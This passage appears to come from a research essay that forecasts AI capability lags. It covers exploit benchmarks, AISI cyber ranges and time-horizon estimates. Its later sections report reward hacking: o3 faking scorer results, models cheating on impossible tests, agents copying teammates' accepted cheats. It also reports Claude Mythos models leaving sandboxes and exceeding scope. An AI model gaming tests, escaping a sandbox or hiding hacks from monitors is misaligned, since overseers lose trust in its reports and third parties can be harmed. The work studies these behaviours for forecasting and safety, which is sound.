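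Money is also a skewed measure of ability. In the original study, two contracts accounted for 92% of the value of the recent attacks that models reproduced. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 contracts for $3.7 million, $3.5 million of it from one contract. The amount a model took depended mainly on how much the contract held, and Xiao, Killian and colleagues found no meaningful link between that amount and the complexity of the attack. Over a year, the share of recent contracts that models could exploit rose 28-fold, from 2% to 56%, while the money rose 920-fold, from $5,000 to $4.6 million.

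A doubling time of 0.7 months would multiply the money taken about 145,000 times in a year. Twelve contracts don't hold enough for that, and Mythos Preview has already exploited all of them. But the money taken does reflect how fully a model uses a flaw, which a success rate misses. On the contract that earned Opus 4.5 $3.5 million, GPT-5 took only $1.1 million because it attacked fewer of the places where the flaw could be used.

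### What makes the lag longer or shorter

Even within smart contracts, the number of steps left after finding a flaw clearly affects how often a model can exploit it. Huang and colleagues rated an attack as hard if writing it would take more than two hours. Opus 4.6's Exploit score fell from 43% on medium cases to 13% on hard ones, while its Detect score fell only from 29% to 23%. GPT-5.5 still scored higher on Exploit than on Detect in hard cases, at 33% against 28%, so a long attack that is difficult for one model may be manageable for another.

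Long chains produce a gap between finding and acting in web applications too. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated in November 2026, tests models on 100 web systems without showing them the source code. Each system has four stages, from the first break to the complete attack. Claude Opus 5 led with 22 complete attacks and 178 stages. The complete attacks account for 88 of those stages, and the other 90 must come from at least 30 more systems, since an unfinished attack has at most three stages. The model therefore completed the first stage in at least 52 systems and the whole attack in at most 42% of those. The first stage already involves some acting, so the gap between finding a flaw and completing the attack could be wider.

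Testers can add or remove steps without meaning to. Peng and colleagues also tested models on 22 real attacks from after mid-February 2026, with no hints. The best model detected 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts by five models made a profit. The lack of profit, which suggests a large positive lag, probably reflects the set-up as much as the models' ability. On SCONE-bench, a similar task, Opus 4.5 had exploited 65% of recent contracts, though it is older than any of the Claude models in Peng and colleagues' tests. SCONE-bench gave it the source code, the contract's balances, a tool for planning trades and a million units of the blockchain's currency to start with. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens they needed, often by borrowing, and many failed to put those steps together.

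Defences also lengthen the lag between finding a flaw and exploiting it. The smart-contract tests have no defence like a browser's sandbox to stop a model from using a flaw to take money, and OpenAI notes that widely used contracts get more scrutiny than those in EVMbench. However, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, and that the gap might narrow.

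Clear feedback shortens the gap between finding a flaw and exploiting it. An agent attacking a contract can see its balance after every attempt. Huang and colleagues found that agents often made no profit for many rounds while they worked out the flaw, then tried a small transaction and took most of the money within the next few rounds. An agent searching for flaws gets no such signal, because it can't tell from looking at a codebase whether one flaw is left or none.

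The size of the search mostly affects when a model begins to find flaws. Xiao, Killian and colleagues ran GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws, and it found and exploited two flaws. A real attacker independently used one of them four days after the agent found it. The run cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract, and most of that went on contracts where GPT-5 found nothing. A large search can delay both finding and exploiting, and leave almost no time between them.

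A positive lag is therefore most likely where a model that has found a flaw must still complete many steps or get past strong defences, and can't easily tell whether it is making progress. Where exploiting a flaw takes a few steps with instant feedback, as in the simpler contracts and web flaws, the lag for a model working unaided is likely to be close to zero. The lag becomes negative when somebody else supplies a flaw that would take a large search to find, because the model can then exploit flaws it could not have found.

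## How long does it take for separate skills to become complete multi-step work?

Breaking into a company's network takes many different skills, and a model may pass a short test of each one well before it can combine them in a single attack. Evidence from security suggests that this second kind of lag lasts between a few months and about a year. Short tests are cheaper to build and run than long ones, so their results could give early warning of a model that can complete the whole task.

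### Narrow tasks and simulated networks

AISI measures the two abilities separately. Each of its narrow tasks tests one skill, such as breaking a cipher, attacking a website or working out what a program does without its source code. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses 70 of these tasks. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest eight suit an expert with at least ten years of experience.

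AISI's simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges, test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. One range, The Last Ones, imitates the network of a company with about 20 machines. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, ending with the theft of data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups these steps into nine milestones. AISI usually estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours, although the abstract of *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* gives 14. The network is an easy target because its builders left a route through it, nobody defends it, and the model is not penalized for setting off alarms.

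AI models took about a year to go from their first success on an expert-level narrow task to their first complete attack. No model could complete any of AISI's expert-level tasks before April 2025, according to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. A year later, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a multi-step attack, in three of ten attempts.

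The lag may have been much shorter at a higher threshold. Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of expert tasks, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. If no earlier model had reached 60% on the expert tasks, the lag at that threshold was only the time between the two versions.

Average progress through the network rose well before any model finished it. With a budget of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed 1.7 steps on average and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. With 100 million tokens, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, half the attack, but never finished. Testers who counted only complete attacks would have recorded zero for every model before Mythos Preview. The measured lag also depends on the token budget, which anyone can increase without being better at hacking.

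In the chain-of-steps model, completing all 32 steps in three attempts out of ten requires a success rate of about 96% per step. An AI with that success rate at every step would complete about 18 steps on average, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. Its failures therefore seem to have come more often late in the attack, perhaps at a few hard steps. A forecaster who assumed that every step was equally difficult would have misjudged how close it was to finishing.

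### Equal on short tasks, unequal on long ones

In July 2026, AISI compared two open-weight models from China with older closed ones. AISI treats the time open-weight models take to catch up as time for defenders to prepare, but the comparison also shows how misleading short tests can be.

| Open-weight model | Narrow tasks | The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Level with Opus 4.6, four months older | Level with Opus 4.5, almost seven months older |
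| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Level with Opus 4.5, five months older | Below Sonnet 4.5, seven months older |

GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks at all four levels of difficulty. On the long task it performed about as well as Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months before Opus 4.6, so it was about that much further behind on the long task than on the narrow ones. DeepSeek V4-Pro was at least two months further behind. AISI considers the results from its simulated networks weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models.

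GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI warns that such a stall may mean the model lacks the security skill for the next step, or that it can't keep planning and working for long enough. If one skill is missing, a narrow test of that skill could show when models are about to get past that step. If the weakness is in long-range planning, better training for long tasks of any kind could remove it, and narrow security tests wouldn't show that change coming. Testers could help distinguish these explanations by starting a fresh run at the step where the model stalled.

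Irregular's tests suggest that long-range work is a large part of the problem. The company tests models on single-skill tasks and on CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well at individual tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, follow a branching plan, or repair their own errors. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 22 single-skill tasks at least once, but Sol succeeded in only 28% of its attempts at the long scenarios.

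A later comparison with GPT-6 Astra gives slightly lower figures for Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills: attacking networks | 94% | 100% |
| Single skills: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single skills: avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |
| Long scenarios | 27% | 59% |

The success rate on long scenarios more than doubled, while the single-skill rates rose by between 1 and 15 percentage points, as the chain-of-steps model predicts. In a scenario with ten equally difficult steps, raising the success rate per step from 88% to 95% would be enough to raise the overall rate from 27% to 59%. Small gains on short tests where scores are already high can therefore be a sign of large gains on long tasks.

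At a threshold of 50%, Irregular's results show a lag of at least two months. GPT-5.5 had passed on all three groups of single skills when OpenAI released it in April 2026, but Sol had still not passed on the long scenarios in July. Astra passed on them in September. The lag was probably longer than two months, because an earlier model may have passed the single-skill tests before GPT-5.5 did.

A model doesn't need to be strong at everything to complete a long attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July. The model did not gain full control through any of the 41 browser-engine flaws in ExploitBench, while the leading models did so through 20 on average. It still completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, because attacking a weakly defended network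 doesn't require that skill. Browser exploitation would therefore have given no early warning that Kimi K3 could carry out a network attack.

### From The Last Ones to Zero Energy

By the time of the Kimi K3 study, four closed models had also completed The Last Ones, the best of them in seven of ten attempts. AISI had also been building harder networks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the hardest of these, which imitates a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately build a route into it.

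GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at Zero Energy. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs that it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the typical effort involved:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
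| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

OpenAI's models thus went from complete failure to complete success in one generation, or about two months. The change in ability may have been less abrupt. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes AISI's view that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Still, Sol could already do nearly all of Irregular's single-skill tasks, and those scores did not indicate that the next model would succeed every time on a harder network.

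A mistake in the set-up gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, roughly as if an attacker had already got a foothold. The network had automated defences but no security team watching it, and it was smaller than most company networks. AISI also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, which is the right choice for measuring capability. The results show that the two models can plan and finish a long attack without being given the steps, but not whether they could do so while people were trying to stop them.

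AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, and the first models to succeed did so the first time AISI ran the test. AISI therefore learned that models had the ability but got no advance warning from the test. According to Thesis9, AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026 and sees no sign of a slowdown.

### Time horizons

There are too few simulated networks to support a trend. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by placing tasks of every length on one scale. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. As *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that predicts the model's success rate from task length, and the time horizon is the length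 at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. The model does not have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. More attempts would have helped only on the tasks with mixed results.

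AISI applies the method to its narrow cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 16 minutes. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, made a separate estimate for offensive security with the help of ten professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the best models in that study, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, had a horizon of about three hours at a 50% success rate.

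Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers summarise the trend as a doubling time. METR (2026) put it at 196.5 days for software tasks since 2019. A reanalysis of METR's data, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found faster growth.

| Tasks | Source | Doubling time | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, since 2019 | METR | 6.5 months | 5.3 to 7.3 months on an earlier set of tasks |
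| Software, since late 2024 | AISI, from METR's data | 4.2 months | 4.0 if Mythos Preview counts |
| Software | Reanalysis of METR's data | 4.3 months | 3.7 to 5.1 months |
| Cyber, estimate of November 2025 | AISI | 8 months | – |
| Cyber, since late 2024 | AISI | 4.7 months | 4.1 to 5.0 if any one model is left out |
| Cyber, since 2019 | Lyptus Research | 9.8 months | – |
| Cyber, since 2024 | Lyptus Research | 5.7 months | – |

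The estimates for recent years agree fairly well, but they are already out of date. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 did much better than AISI's trend predicted, and AISI could not say whether their results marked the start of a faster trend. Mythos Preview succeeded every time on all six of AISI's tasks that take experts eight hours or more. The longest takes 12 hours, so the tests can't measure how much further the model's time horizon extends.

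METR has the same difficulty. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Opus 4.6 a software horizon of about 12 hours (95% confidence interval: 5.3 to 66 hours). METR considers any figure above 16 hours on that set of tasks unreliable. METR (2026) also found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that models' abilities are becoming harder to measure.

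### Deriving a lag from two horizons

If a horizon is H hours today and doubles every d months, it reaches a task of T hours in

d × log₂(T / H) months.

On this basis, going from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to the 20 hours of The Last Ones should take 6.2 doublings, or 29 months at AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months. Sonnet 4.5 was not the leading model at the time, so the actual wait should have been somewhat shorter. GPT-6 Astra reliably solved a harder network about a year after Sonnet 4.5 came out. Its budget was far larger than 2.5 million tokens, and the trend had sped up. Either change could make such a forecast badly wrong.

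For finding and acting, suppose testers have measured a horizon for each, H_f and H_a, with doubling times d_f and d_a. The lag on a task of length T is then

lag(T) = d_a × log₂(T / H_a) − d_f × log₂(T / H_f).

When both horizons take the same time, d, to double, the lag simplifies to d × log₂(H_f / H_a) and is the same for every task. When the acting horizon grows faster, the lag shrinks. In a hypothetical example, models can find flaws in tasks of up to eight hours and act on them in tasks of up to two hours. The finding horizon doubles every six months.

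| Length of task | Months until finding | Lag if acting doubles every 6 months | Lag if acting doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 6 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 64 hours | 18 | 12 months | 2 months |
| 128 hours | 24 | 12 months | 0 |

The acting horizon starts two doublings behind the finding horizon. At the faster rate, it gains one doubling a year and catches up after two years. A defender who measured a 12-month lag on today's tasks and expected the same lag on harder ones would greatly overestimate the time available.

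No published pair of curves separates finding problems from acting on them, but comparing general software work with offensive security shows how uncertain such an estimate would be. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on software and three hours on security, a gap of two doublings. At Lyptus Research's recent doubling time of 5.7 months, security would take about 11 months to reach the February 2026 software horizon. Across the confidence interval for the software horizon alone, that estimate ranges from five to 25 months. In April 2026, Mythos Preview was completing AISI's 8-to-12-hour security tasks every time. AISI's tasks differ from the ones Lyptus Research used, but the 11-month estimate was probably much too long.

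### Choosing a fix and writing one

Ordinary software work offers a more direct comparison between recognising a good solution and producing one. Miserendino, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI built *SWE-Lancer* (2025) from freelance programming jobs that had paid a total of $1 million. In one kind of task, a model wrote the fix, and automatic tests checked whether the software then worked. In the other, it acted as the manager, choosing among fixes proposed by freelancers, and passed if it picked the same one as the real manager.

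Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, choosing correctly in 44.9% of the management tasks and writing a working fix in 26.2% of the programming tasks. The gap of 19 percentage points somewhat overstates how much better it was at choosing than at programming, because a model that picks at random will sometimes be right. The two groups also contained different jobs, so the figures don't show how often a model that chooses correctly can also write a working fix.

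The gap did not last. In the same month, February 2025, OpenAI reported that its research agent, deep research, chose correctly about 51% of the time and wrote working fixes about 46% of the time. By November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was solving 79.9% of the programming tasks, well above the best score for choosing fixes at the start of the year, although it may have been tested on a revised version. One likely reason is that developers can train a model to write code by checking whether the code passes tests, while a manager's choice between two workable proposals is partly a matter of taste.

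## When a model notices a loophole in its own task, does it use it?

Developers who reward a model for writing code that passes tests also reward code that passes without doing the job. Submitting such code is called reward hacking. Suppose a model has to write a program that checks whether a number is prime, and the test tries only 7, 10, 13 and 15. A program that contains only the answers for those four numbers will pass, but it will fail on 17.

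To do this, the model has to recognise that the test covers only four numbers, be able to write a program that takes advantage of this, and choose to hand it in. If r is the share of loopholes a model recognises, u the share of those it is able to use, and w the share of usable ones it chooses to use when nobody tells it to cheat, the hacking rate that testers observe is

h = r × u × w.

Three invented models could have the same observed rate for different reasons:

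| Model | Recognises (r) | Able to use (u) | Chooses to use (w) | Observed rate (h) | Rate if told to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 90% | 100% | 9% | 9% |
| B | 90% | 10% | 100% | 9% | 9% |
| C | 100% | 90% | 10% | 9% | 90% |

Only Model B has a gap between finding loopholes and using them that could be an early sign of a later ability. Model C can already do both, and a new instruction or a different setting could raise its rate of loophole use tenfold without any change to the model.

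Using a loophole is often easy. The prime-number cheat takes one line, so the chain-of-steps model predicts almost no lag between recognising it and being able to use it. Other loopholes are harder to use, and METR found in 2025 that many attempts at reward hacking failed. A tester who counts only successful hacks can't tell a model that didn't try from one that tried and failed. *HackTrace* (2026), which detects shortcuts from a coding agent's internal activity, concludes that developers should train such detectors on what the agent attempted, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

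### From simple agents to o3

Early evidence suggested that reward hacking increased with capability. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four environments with flawed rewards. They varied the agents' capability by changing the size of the model, how finely the agent could control its actions, how noisy its observations were and how long it trained. More capable agents often earned more of the flawed reward while doing worse at what the designers wanted. In some cases, the agent's behavior changed abruptly above a certain level of capability, and its true performance fell sharply.

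Extrapolating from weaker agents would have missed these shifts, which Pan and colleagues describe as a challenge for monitoring. But the agents learned to exploit the reward by being trained on it, so the experiment did not separately measure whether they recognised the flaw. METR makes a similar point about older game-playing systems, which could not have known they were cheating because they had no general knowledge of what their designers intended.

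METR's 2025 report focused on o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. An early version hacked its task, meaning that it exploited a loophole, in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. Hacking was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that hacking was more common on RE-Bench because o3 could see the whole scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR used a different scaffold for them.

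In one case, o3 had to write a fast program, and the scorer compared the program's output with a correct answer calculated earlier. o3's program looked up that answer and returned it. It also interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to run almost infinitely fast. METR then asked o3 ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On some other tasks, o3 reliably said that its hacks were what the user wanted.

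The ten answers show that o3 could recognise the plan as illegitimate when asked, but not that it had considered whether the plan was legitimate before it acted. METR did find that o3 had reasoned about the hacks in the thoughts it wrote before answering, so it hadn't found them by accident.

Instructions made little difference on another RE-Bench task. Whether METR told o3 to solve it in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack, it still planned a hack in most runs. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. METR's human testers had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had done anything similar, though the testers also had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

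These rates are probably too low. For an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, METR compared two ways of finding hacks: inspecting unusually high scores, and having another model read the runs. Together the two methods found five hacks, but only two were found by both.

### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests in existing benchmarks so that correct code would fail. In the prime-number example, a changed test might require the code to report that 7 is not prime. The instructions told models to put the written description of the task first, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted it. Any model that passed had therefore cheated, so there was no need to judge which high scores had been earned honestly.

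The benchmark has 349 tasks from real software projects and 103 hard programming puzzles, each in two versions. In the one-off version, a single expected answer is wrong, while in the conflicting version the test requires two incompatible answers. GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off software tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off puzzles.

A pass shows that a model was able to use a loophole and did. A model that fails may have lacked the ability or the inclination, and changing the instructions can help show which. On the conflicting puzzles, Zhong and colleagues tried four prompts. In the loosest, they told the model to follow the description, pass all the tests and leave the test files alone. In the strictest, they told it to stop if it found a flawed test and not to force a pass.

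| Model | Cheating rate, loosest prompt | Cheating rate, strictest prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| o3 | More than 85% | 33% |

The prompts made no significant difference to the models' scores on the original puzzles, so the strict one didn't make them worse at programming. GPT-5 was able to cheat on at least 92% of these tasks, and a forecaster who saw only the 1% rate would have badly underestimated that ability. The loosest prompt is slightly unfair because it contains two requests that can't both be met, but both models still cheated more than 85% of the time when Zhong and colleagues left out the request to pass all the tests.

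The effect of instructions on cheating depends on the model and the task. On the software tasks, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's cheating rate only from 54% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. Letting the models hand a faulty task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

More capable models generally cheated more in Zhong and colleagues' tests, as Pan and colleagues would have predicted. But Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7. Limited ability probably still prevented some cheating. Models cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks than on those of hard tasks, possibly because a model has to understand the code before it can get round the test.

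### Recognising a hack in a transcript

If models could recognize loopholes well before they began to use them, developers could test for recognition as an early warning of hacking. One way to test for it is to show a model the record of a finished task and ask whether the agent cheated. Zhong and colleagues did this with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, using thousands of records from their own tests. The models caught 86% to 89% of the cheats on the puzzles. On the software tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50%, and Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

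Some of the missed cheats came with a plausible excuse. In one, the task was to stop using an outdated setting, but a test passed only if the program gave that setting priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that gave it priority and said this kept the program compatible with older versions. Opus 4 accepted the explanation.

The TRACE dataset, described in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), tests recognition more directly. It contains generated records of coding agents gaming their tasks, which people verified. The detector looks for hacks by comparing records with one another instead of judging each on its own. In some records, a user trusts the agent and accepts the hacked result, which can mislead the detector.

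The table compares recognizing a loophole with using it, for the same model or closely related models. The Llama figures come from the small-model study that measured understanding of a loophole separately from use.

| Model | Recognition | Use |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | Called its plan unintended in 10 of 10 answers | 14 of 20 runs on another task |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Caught 42–50% of cheats in software tasks | Cheated on fewer than half of one-off software tasks |
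| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Opus 4 caught 57–65% of cheats in software tasks | Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of conflicting software tasks |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.82 | 0.48 |

Subtracting one column from the other would be a mistake, because Sonnet 4's recognition score is a share of other agents' cheats, some of which came with excuses, while its cheating rate is a share of its own tasks. A model that has just written a cheat also has information that someone reading the transcript may lack. Sonnet 4 may therefore recognise a far larger share of its own loopholes than of other agents' cheats.

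None of these studies tracks both recognition and use of the same loopholes across several generations of one model family. They therefore don't provide the lag L(θ) for reward hacking, or show whether recognition or use comes first. The o3 and Llama results do show that recognising a loophole, or understanding it well, need not determine how often a model uses it.

### More capable models that break the rules less

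Agents can also cheat by using files or credentials that the task doesn't allow. An agent usually works in a sandbox, a closed environment that it is supposed to stay inside. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Claude Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

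By contrast, the models' security skills grew. Mythos 5 was already far ahead of Opus 4.8 on tasks such as writing exploits, according to Anthropic, and each of the next releases was at least as capable overall.

| Model | Security skill | Going outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Slightly above Mythos Preview | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) | At or above Mythos 5 | Significantly less often than Mythos 5 |
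| Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) | At or above Mythos 5.1 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 (9 November 2026) | Improved at finding flaws | 3.1% |

The entry on behaviour for Mythos 5.1 comes from a summary in Anthropic's system card, which may rest on a different test. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 is better at finding flaws and less prone to escaping its sandbox. METR (2026) also judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with results that testers can check. Fable 5.1 is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with stricter safeguards.

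A similar change happened earlier in 2026. Mythos Preview was much better than Opus 4.6 at exploiting Firefox, but it cheated less on impossible tasks. *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, gives these rates:

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding tasks, no warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Impossible coding tasks, told not to cheat | 37.5% | 20.0% |
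| Impossible computer-use tasks, neutral prompt | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Impossible computer-use tasks, told not to cheat | 31.6% | 3.8% |

On the computer-use tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated more often when it was told not to. The increase may be due to chance, but it means testers can't assume that telling a model not to cheat will make it cheat less.

A model's propensity to use loopholes can rise or fall between releases, partly because it depends on details of training. Anthropic found that some computer-use exercises in Mythos 5.1's training had accidentally rewarded guessing credentials, and that related hacking had spread to exercises the model hadn't trained on. The company removed the exercises that rewarded guessing from future training. A fix like this can quickly lower the hacking rate without removing any skill, and a new mistake could raise it again. In a later post on its security incidents,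 Anthropic said reducing reward hacking in training becomes harder as models advance.

Despite the lower rates, newer models may still be able to leave a sandbox. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, an incident Anthropic rated as low-severity. The earlier high rate was also not just a product of artificial tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs of a security exercise with internet access, and that its actions affected real people and organisations.

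The fall from 39% to about 3% may not be due entirely to a change in inclination. METR warned in 2025 that penalising the hacks a monitor catches may teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses, and that testers would need to look more carefully if obvious hacking stopped. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among its most capable models at completing hidden side tasks without detection, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the suspicion of being tested influenced Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

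Even so, the drop from 39% is hard to explain by ability. If that figure had measured how well Mythos 5 could reach outside its sandbox, a more capable successor should have scored at least as high.

### One accepted cheat

A model can also become more or less likely to exploit a loophole without any change to the model itself. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test, as in ImpossibleBench, and instructions not to cheat to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Agents running gpt-5.6-luna, an OpenAI model, cheated 7% of the time when they worked alone.

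Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code that teammates had submitted. The record labelled code as accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it didn't. When agents could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of them cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

A separate experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheat | One | Three |
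|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

All three models were below a 50% threshold before the first accepted cheat and above it afterwards. A tester who judged the ability to act by what agents did unasked would have concluded that the models gained it at that moment, although nobody had retrained or replaced them.

But Vaid acknowledges that a teammate's cheat might also have taught the agents how to cheat, which would make the change partly one of ability. Every correct solution failed the faulty test, and the record gave agents an example of code that passed. Many agents also copied cheats that they could see had not been approved. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw a rejected one still cheated.

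Other experiments suggest that many agents could already cheat without being shown how. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence telling teams that the system would accept any code that passed the tests they could see. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated, while only 4 of 68 team agents cheated without it. The sentence doesn't explain how to cheat, so at least 44% of the agents could work that out themselves. Showing lone agents a working cheat without saying where it came from had a smaller effect, raising the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60. Permission therefore seems to explain much of the rise, and the example may have contributed to the rest.

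Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it could see a teammate's accepted cheat. It could almost certainly have cheated too, since it had working code to copy. This result may not hold for other Claude models or settings. Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from teammates' code far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

The effect partly carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%, so most of the effect had disappeared.

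Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see six neighbours' unlabelled code. One agent in each network cheated on purpose. Cheating among the others rose from 11% in the next round to 30% three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the rest. When honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty, the rate after three rounds was 12%. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

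### Forecasting capability and propensity separately

The rate at which a model is observed hacking its tasks is a lower bound on its ability to do so. The highest rate in any setting is a better lower bound than the average, because one setting in which GPT-5 cheats 92% of the time shows that it has the ability, even if the rate is 1% elsewhere. A forecaster who treats the average as capability will predict that the ability to act arrives later than it does, and defenders will think they still have time to prepare when the model can already act.

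Tests of security skill suggest that the next Claude model will probably be better at leaving its sandbox, so the fall in the rate from 39% to 3.1% should not be read as a fall in capability. A lower rate also doesn't guarantee fewer incidents, since about thirteen times as many runs would produce the same number.

Whether a model's capability or its propensity matters more depends on who decides to exploit the flaw. A criminal who asks a model to exploit one has already decided, so the date when the model becomes able to do it matters more, provided the model doesn't refuse and its safeguards don't block the request. When a company leaves an agent to work alone, whether the agent uses a loophole depends on its propensity to do so. The company then needs to know both what the agent can do and how often it does it in conditions like the company's.

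Testers could give every generation of models the same set of flawed tasks in three ways. First, they would ask the model to list the flaws, which measures recognition. Next, they would point out each flaw and tell the model to use it, which measures ability. Finally, they would give it the task without mentioning flaws, both alone and beside agents whose cheats an automatic check has accepted. The first two results could show how long ability lags behind recognition, and perhaps whether that lag is changing across generations. The third would give a range of cheating rates, which for gpt-5.6-luna already runs from 7% for an agent working alone to 100% for one that has seen three accepted cheats.

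## Does knowing what would persuade someone come before persuading them?

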